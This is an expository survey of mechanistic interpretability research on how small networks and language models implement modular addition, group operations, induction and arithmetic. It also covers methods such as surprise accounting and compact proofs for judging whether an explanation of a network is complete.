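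For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without the key frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which shows that the circuit was already forming. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the weights shrank sharply and test loss dropped. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore came last, when weight decay removed the memorised solution that had been interfering with the network's answers.

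Weight decay seems to drive the change because memorising more examples takes more weight, while the rule takes the same amount for any number of examples. Experiments support this. The network never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). It generalised immediately with at least 60% of the pairs in the training set, but hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes with 10% or 20%.

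Barez and colleagues report that this picture of two competing circuits has since led to successful predictions. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used it to predict and then observe "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after further training on too little data. Other researchers have induced or removed grokking by changing the size of the starting weights, and have found it outside algorithmic tasks. The two loss measures are harder to use elsewhere because computing them requires knowing the final frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the jump would come.

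Their analysis also left open why a network ends up with one set of frequencies rather than another. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this in a simpler network with no attention, mostly at p = 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows fastest until it dominates the neuron. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

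He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but at different points. In the second stage, after memorisation, the weights still grow while weight decay prunes each neuron's minor frequencies, and test loss falls sharply. In the third, weight decay dominates and slowly perfects the solution. But in the 2023 network, the total size of the weights was already falling while the circuit formed. The order of events is similar, but the boundaries between the stages may depend on the network and the training settings.

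*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) addresses the separate question of why training leads to waves at all. It points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can represent modular addition. It also argues that earlier theory assumed part of what needs explaining by analysing the weights in terms of waves from the outset. It instead starts from statistics of the training data and traces how they shape the first updates to the weights.

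### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that the same task can have a second solution. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and called the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. When they made attention constant, so that every head weighted a and b equally regardless of their values, the networks still learned to add perfectly. A head with constant attention has no δ term, so it can't multiply waves. These networks instead used a procedure that the researchers named the Pizza.

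Pizza also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between them. In formulas, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

For any answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can identify the answer by finding which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. The midpoint's angle is either half the angle of the sum or half a turn away from that. Doubling it gives the angle of the sum in both cases, because the extra half turn becomes a full turn.

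The MLP does the doubling with absolute values, which its ReLU neurons can easily compute (a ReLU neuron replaces negative inputs with zero). One rough recipe is |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The last step compares the result with each candidate answer, as in the Clock, and gives the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is what distinguishes Pizza from Clock, since it makes the score depend on how far apart the two inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2, and the Clock scores them identically. Pizza produces a much weaker signal for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint falls near the centre:

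| Candidate answer | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 5 + 4 | Pizza, 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.81 | −0.20 |

Zhong and colleagues measured this difference with a metric they called distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the right answer's logit depends mainly on a − b and nearer 1 if it doesn't. Their constant-attention network scored 0.17 and their ordinary transformer 0.85. A second test checks whether small changes to a's embedding and to b's embedding affect a logit in the same way, as they do in Pizza but generally not in the Clock. The constant-attention network scored 99% on this test and the ordinary one 33%.

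When they also reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely at particular distances between a and b. Using three circles raised accuracy to 91%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. The network also had three fainter circles that covered exactly the pairs the main ones handle badly, and with all six its accuracy was 100%.

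To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock, perhaps because extra width adds more to the MLP than to attention. There were exceptions to the boundary, and after several tries the researchers obtained a Pizza from a very wide transformer with ordinary attention.

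Neither algorithm described every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met the researchers' strict standard for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those unexplained. Even on this simple task, explaining one trained network did not establish how another worked.

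### Later revisions

Both papers from 2023 described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the neurons turn one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for Pizza networks. Each neuron responds to the midpoint at its own phase, or starting point on the wave, and its output wave has twice that phase. Adding up the neurons' outputs resembles estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral equal to exactly two thirds of cos(w(a+b−c)), apart from the distance factor. Yip and colleagues could then bound the error of a real MLP from its weights, without running every input.

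He and colleagues found a compatible result in their own network. Each neuron contributes the right signal plus some noise that depends on the neuron's phase. When the phases are spread evenly, most of the noise cancels. In their idealised version of the network, this leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1.

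They also tested which feature of the neurons matters by replacing ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with the cube or a straight line. The cube and the straight line lack the even part (the part that treats x and −x alike) that angle doubling needs.

Two papers from 2025 argue that Clock and Pizza aren't really different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but a network can approximate this method.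 Neurons at one frequency are active for a band of points on that frequency's circle. The right answer lies inside the band at every frequency, while a wrong answer usually falls outside at least one band.

On this view, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one plan, just as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs over a wide range of p. A network can work with a single frequency, but they rarely found one that did.

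In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and examined what each group receives as input. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation fitted a flat disc, the shape that midpoints make, whereas a true Clock would have produced a circle. The two designs also gave nearly indistinguishable results across hundreds of newly trained networks.

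This may happen because an attention head outputs the average of the two values plus a product term, and the average alone is a Pizza midpoint. If the inputs to the neurons form a disc, the product term must contribute little, and the MLP must do most of the multiplying. The 2023 evidence couldn't easily have revealed this, because a network using the Pizza algorithm also has circular embeddings, a few key frequencies and logits shaped like cosines.

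The question isn't fully settled. The result from Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concerns the first layer of neurons, and the logits of the two original networks did depend on distance to very different degrees. Yip and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that Pizza networks use a second set of waves, at twice each key frequency, to compensate for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, which makes their logits look more like a Clock's. The dispute is about the middle of the 2023 account, while its beginning and end have held up well.

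### Why this analysis was possible

This work was much easier on modular addition than it would be on most tasks, partly because there are few enough inputs to try them all. This let the researchers draw each neuron's activity as a complete 113-by-113 grid and take its Fourier transform. With only a sample of the inputs, they would have had to guess each neuron's activity on the rest.

Researchers also knew the rule, so they knew what to look for. Modular multiplication shows how much this matters. Researchers who examined networks trained on it found every frequency present and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead applies a set of waves suited to multiplication. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 × 6 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. The numbers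 go round a circle again when arranged by exponent instead of by size, but someone who didn't know the rule would have little reason to try that order.

The fixed meaning of each token is the feature most likely to be missing from other tasks. The network starts with no information about what "5" means or that it comes after "4". Training can place "5" at the right angle because "5" plays the same role in every example. Nanda and colleagues would have found the same circles if they had shuffled the numerals before training and kept the new labels throughout. But if the labels changed from one prompt to the next, no fixed angle would be right for "5", and the embeddings would contain no stable waves.

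Some of the circuit can still work when the prompt assigns values to variables. In the transformer that *Assign and Add* (2026) examines, attention fetches a variable's value, and a later MLP does the modular addition much as it would for ordinary numbers. But the values are still numbers with fixed meanings, so the embeddings can supply their angles. The embeddings can't do this for in-context algebra, where every symbol gets its meaning from the prompt.

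## Judging whether an explanation is complete

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition held up under several interventions but was still incomplete, and the usual experiments may not reveal such gaps. Fully specified tasks allow a stricter check because a network's accuracy on them is a definite number, which anyone who fully understands the network should be able to work out from its weights.

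This idea lies behind AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks, which have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform four kinds of simple task. For ARC, explaining one of these networks means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. Even a very crude estimate counts. If a network chooses between ten answers, for example, someone can estimate its accuracy at 10% without ever looking at the weights. ARC therefore grades estimates, and it does so in two ways.

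Hilton proposes the simpler target, which is to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC compares the two methods by their mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true accuracy). A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages over many networks. It can train these from different random starts or, with less computing, add noise to the weights of one network.

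Surprise accounting is more demanding. It measures, in bits, how much an explanation relies on coincidence. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11 bits, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. The analyst adds up the surprise from every check made on the weights, then adds any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the estimate. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. A higher total suggests that some facts counted as separate coincidences have a common cause.

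### Ten weights and two numbers

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of values called the hidden state:

new state = ReLU(W × old state + v × input)

After the network reads the last number, another set of weights turns the state into one logit for each position. The smallest network has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so it has 2 weights from the input, 4 between the neurons and 4 to the logits. With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one.

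ARC also built a version by hand that is always correct and easier to follow. Neuron A adds the new input and neuron B subtracts it. Each neuron also subtracts its own old value and adds the other's. If the inputs are 3 and 5, A is 3 and B is 0 after the first step. At the second step, A becomes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and B becomes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU sets to 0. The logit for the first position is A − B = 2 and the logit for the second is B − A = −2, so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was.

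The trained network's weights have the same signs but aren't as neat. To find out how often it errs, call the first number x, the second y, and the second position's logit minus the first's D. The network is right if D is positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger. As long as the same neurons are active, D is a linear function of the inputs:

D = ax − by

where a and b are positive. On a graph with x and y as axes, there are six such regions, each a wedge with its point at the origin.

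Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x = y, and there it is enough to know which of a and b is larger. In one of them, for example, x and y are both positive, y > x, and b > a, so by > ax and D is negative, as it should be. The other two wedges contain the line x = y, and the network is always right in them only if a and b are equal. In the trained network, a and b differ by about one part in 2,048.

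The error rate follows from that difference. In these two wedges, the network changes its answer along the line ax = by instead of x = y. The slopes of the two lines differ by 1/2,048, which near a slope of 1 means an angle of half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. Two such slivers make 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. The inputs come from a normal distribution and are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is

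1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

The calculated rate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

For surprise accounting, ARC counts one bit for the sign of each of the 10 weights and one for whether each of the 4 weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size, for a total of 14 bits. Comparing a with b in the four easy wedges adds 4 bits. Finding them equal to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two wedges adds 11 bits each, or 22. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. This is the least rigorous step in the argument because ARC doesn't measure that optimisation.

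### Thirty-two weights, then 432

Checking every region works for ten weights but soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network ARC studied closely takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's parts to avoid repeating similar checks, and produced two estimates that take different amounts of computing and are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure of its understanding of this network than of the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network of the same kind with 99.99% accuracy.

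The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3% of the time. Each neuron can be on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable job instead. It decoded five, numbering the neurons from 0:

| Neuron | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum |
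| 7 | The maximum so far, minus the latest number |
| 6 | The maximum without the second most recent number, minus the latest number |
| 1 | The maximum without the third most recent number, minus the latest number |

All the maxima include zero as one of the numbers. After the inputs 4, 9 and 7, neuron 7 holds 9 − 7 = 2, so the latest number isn't the largest. Neuron 6 leaves out the 9 and holds 7 − 7 = 0, so the latest number would be the largest without the 9. Together, these values show that 7 is the second-largest.

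ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. That network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't be using quite the same design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its own version. ARC also ignored the approximation errors in its descriptions, which matter more as the neurons become more complicated. ARC understands part of how the trained network works but can't turn this into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

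ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and some readers tried. One fitted the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, whose coefficients depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the reader hadn't examined most of the other neurons and only partly understood how the weights produced the pattern. Keane, another reader, found that the hidden state follows a spiral over time and that the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller correction distinguishes whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. A commenter then asked Keane to use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them in the activations.

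In a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton still described these networks as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret". As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly met the challenge.

ARC has had more success with networks that haven't been trained. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a way to predict the average output of a network with random weights by passing an approximate probability distribution through its layers. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much. Activity in a random network is close to a normal distribution, so the method only has to track small departures from it. Training can create more complicated departures, and ARC doesn't yet have a way to tell which of them to track. AIcrowd, a competition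 platform, calls the same problem "remarkably hard" for trained networks. It and ARC have since opened a contest to improve the method on random ones.

AI systems might soon make progress here. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra analyse, repair and build small networks by working on their weights, with at most 50 runs of a network per task. It passed all 448 tasks in which the weights alone settle the answer, and 256 of 271 in which the answer also depends on a stated statistical assumption, such as normally distributed inputs. ARC's challenge resembles the second group but is harder in one respect, because it requires a method to match sampling, while the benchmark only sets fixed pass marks. Of the model's 243 failures overall, 241 involved trained weights.

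### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Proving that a network's accuracy can't be lower than some figure is stricter than estimating it. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their accuracy averaged 99.92%.

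Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million, proves this figure. That takes around 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations but requires no understanding of how the network works. The researchers wanted to know how much shorter a proof could be if it used the mechanism, which is simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 57.

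One shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the worst order without losing much. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. A still shorter proof groups all numbers well below the maximum together and uses the worst case among them. It takes 2²¹ operations, but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

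Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how little accuracy the guarantee loses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of simplicity and accuracy, and points out that they apply to explanations found by any method. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally better for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

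The main obstacle is that errors accumulate. In the table of attention scores, the pattern of giving larger numbers more attention is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern, so an analyst can replace the whole table with it with little error. But the table is the product of four weight matrices. If the analyst simplifies each matrix separately, the proof has to allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. That allowance is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which is too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

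The errors don't build up like this in the actual network, but a proof can't use that fact unless somebody knows why it is true. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their work, takes this approach with mechanistic estimates.

### Two explanations of the same network

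Proofs have helped in a dispute about networks that combine permutations, or ways of shuffling a set of objects. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network takes the two shuffles as input and has to output the single equivalent one. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and modular addition is another example.

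In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, and finds the answer that best fits the product. Multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to performing one shuffle after the other. The proposal extends the Clock algorithm for modular addition, in which the matrices are rotations.

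Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, a typical neuron detects whether the combined shuffle takes a particular object to a particular target place. It receives one number for the place where the first shuffle puts the object, and another for the place whose contents the second shuffle moves to the target. The numbers cancel only if the two places match, so the neuron does not activate when the object ends up at the target. The 25 pairs of object and place are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. The set of shuffles that take a given object to a given place is called a coset.

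Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's contribution, which stopped the numbers from cancelling, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make the neurons better detectors, further reduced the already tiny loss. They thought the matrix account wouldn't predict this last result.

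Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then tried to turn the coset account into a proof. They trained 100 networks on five-object shuffles, and the proof could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of them. The account describes single neurons correctly, but it doesn't specify how strongly a neuron should respond when the numbers fail to cancel, or how the output weights should use that response. Because the account leaves these details open, the proof had to assume the worst case for them.

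Their own account combines the earlier two. In a network trained on shuffles of four objects, they found vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle has a matrix, as Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had said, which moves the corners onto one another. A neuron that tracks one corner responds only to where the shuffle sends that corner, which produces the cosets. The new account also specifies how the neurons fit together. Because an idealised network of this kind treats all inputs alike, checking one input is enough to check them all, and the proof only has to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal.

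For 45 of the 100 networks, this guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half, the guarantee was 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks did depart from the account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Nobody had noticed this before, because all 100 networks showed the patterns the two earlier papers described.

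They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that couldn't be using the coset method as described, and got results in the same direction. Passing those tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset account. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence, but a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since connected the matrices to how such networks learn.

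### Is there only one explanation?

In the shuffling dispute, both sides described parts of one mechanism, but competing explanations won't always fit together so well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

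The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might carry out their steps. A match passed if changing the neurons had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, with a total of 159 different ways to match their steps to neurons.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to a single interpretation either.

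XOR is an extreme case, since two binary inputs have only four combinations and many explanations can fit all four. Méloux and colleagues also found thousands of valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they acknowledge that large language models may be different. The tests they examined don't require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Compact proofs and surprise accounting do penalize these omissions, which should rule out many of the competing explanations. Neither method guarantees that only one explanation will remain, and two very different explanations could get the same score.

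### How much completeness safety work needs

Pragmatic researchers can reply that safety work doesn't need explanations that meet this standard. Méloux and colleagues note that if two incompatible explanations both predict what a model will do and how to change it, a practical person may not care which is true. Christiano accepts part of the reply. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says developers could push existing safety methods much further than they have, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's.

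ARC puts less effort into full understanding than into producing mechanistic estimates that match sampling, which it generally considers easier. ARC's *Competing with sampling* uses rare catastrophes to explain why. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a developer would need about a billion samples to see it happen once. A good mechanistic estimate could reveal the danger without explaining everything else the model does. On random networks, ARC's method has sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than sampling could detect with similar compute, with an error below 30%.

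Even an explanation that is complete in ARC's sense accounts only for a network's accuracy on one distribution of inputs, and the network could behave quite differently on inputs outside that distribution. A proof of 95% accuracy has a similar limit, because a hidden flaw could lie in the remaining 5%.

How much a gap in an explanation matters depends on the claim being made. Researchers could measure the effect of the subtraction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly, without understanding the rest of the model. But a guarantee that a model has no hidden harmful behaviour must also cover the unexplained parts. For the 432-weight network, that would mean ruling out unexpected behaviour in 11 neurons that ARC couldn't decode.

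## Checking whether toy-model findings hold in language models

Researchers who explain a toy model usually hope that language models work in a similar way. They have checked several such explanations in larger models, and whether an explanation holds depends on how much of it has to match. A language model may contain the same component as a toy model but use it for something else, or it may represent numbers the same way but add them differently.

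### Induction heads

The induction circuit from the first section uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. The earlier head labels each position with the token before it. The later one, called the induction head, finds the position whose label matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If a story mentions someone called Tolliver Quay and "Tolliver" appears again a page later, the circuit can predict "Quay", even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

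The circuit doesn't depend on what either word is, so it also works on random tokens, and researchers can use these to find induction heads. They show the model a string of 50 random tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much of a head's attention goes to the token that followed the current one the first time.

Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in 2021, in two-layer models with no MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning, including in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to do better on later parts. Because the weights of large models are much harder to trace, they defined an induction head by its behaviour. Any head that continued repeated sequences counted, whether or not it used the mechanism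 found in the small models.

By that definition, induction heads are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong ones in all eight small open models it covers, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Disabling the strongest head made a model worse at copying, but disabling the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage. The 2021 account doesn't cover this effect because the networks it describes had no MLPs. Induction heads are still essential for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters could only guess at synthetic sequences after losing all their induction heads, while losing the same number of other heads made little difference.

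Continuing a sequence is only a small part of what people usually mean by in-context learning. A few-shot prompt gives examples and then a new case, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:". The answer, "Lima", appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head can't copy it. Some heads produce a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding the vector for "name the capital" to a model's activations can make it name capitals even when the prompt has no useful examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that some of the heads involved also behave like induction heads on random sequences, while others don't.

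Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the model had no pattern to follow. They then replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores. But heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other, which seems to have misled earlier researchers.

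Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so anyone who studied only that model would have reached a different conclusion.

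The choice of measure mattered even more. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the drop in a model's loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. Yin and Steinhardt also used this measure and found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the difference shrank with scale. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in newer models, and that induction heads matter more at later positions in a text. Long texts repeat names and phrases, so copying lowers the loss even if it helps little with few-shot questions.

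In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. If they are right, the toy finding is a better description of how few-shot learning begins during training than of how a finished model does it.

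### Adding ordinary numbers

The toy networks in the section on modular addition place numbers on circles and add them by combining angles. Language models also use circles for ordinary addition, although they don't obviously need them because ordinary sums don't wrap round. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that MLP layers mainly used low-frequency waves to approximate the size of an answer, while attention layers mainly used high-frequency waves to determine details such as whether the answer was even.

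Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, worked out the shape of these representations in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each number has a position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line and a circle together form a helix, where height gives the number's size and angle gives its remainder when divided by the circle's period. The formula for a number a has nine terms: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for each of the four periods T.

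One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses this helix when it adds. The model was given a sum with the wrong first number, and its activation for that number was replaced with the helix formula's approximation of the activation for the correct number. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for an approximation that used powers of the number instead of a helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect.

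Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models add with the Clock algorithm, though they allow that the models may use other methods at the same time. In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the equals sign, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs build this helix, the step that distinguishes Clock from Pizza in toy networks. Circular representations of the inputs and the answer fit either algorithm.

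Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), and found no single algorithm. They identified a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations, then examined its neurons one by one. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right. Each seemed to follow a simple rule, or heuristic. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron raises the logits of all answers between 150 and 180, and others respond to features such as an even first number. Each rule adds a little to the logit for 158, and together they make it the highest.

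Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a heuristic of this kind, although they chose the categories by eye and accepted loose matches. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on other prompts. The bag of heuristics also developed differently from the toy algorithm. In Pythia-6.9B it grew steadily through training, with no late jump like the one in grokking. However, Nikankin and colleagues began at the first checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier jump.

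Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found something similar by another method. *Circuit Tracing* describes training a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers and tracing which of the substitute's features led to an answer. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

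The last-digit feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where adding a journal's volume number to the year before it was founded gives the year of publication. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The substitute model may have made the process look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, shows in a toy model with a known mechanism that this type of substitute can turn a multi-step chain into a sum of separate one-step paths. This error would produce a result like the two parallel paths. The citation experiment shows that the last-digit feature affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out extra steps in between.

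Much of the apparent conflict between helices and heuristics comes from describing the same thing at different levels. A rule about the last digit is also a rule about position on a circle of ten, as the sum 95 illustrates:

| Fact about the answer | Period of the circle | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| It is odd | 2 | 180° |
| It is a multiple of 5 | 5 | 0° |
| It ends in 5 | 10 | 180° |
| It is between 90 and 100 | 100 | 324° to 360° |

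A neuron that follows one of these rules is active on part of one circle. Nikankin and colleagues, however, regard waves as only part of a more complicated mechanism. The helix fit less well for integer division and for multiplying by 1.5.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", which require addition modulo 12. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It also represents the months on a circle, so anyone familiar with the toy networks would expect it to go halfway round from August instead.

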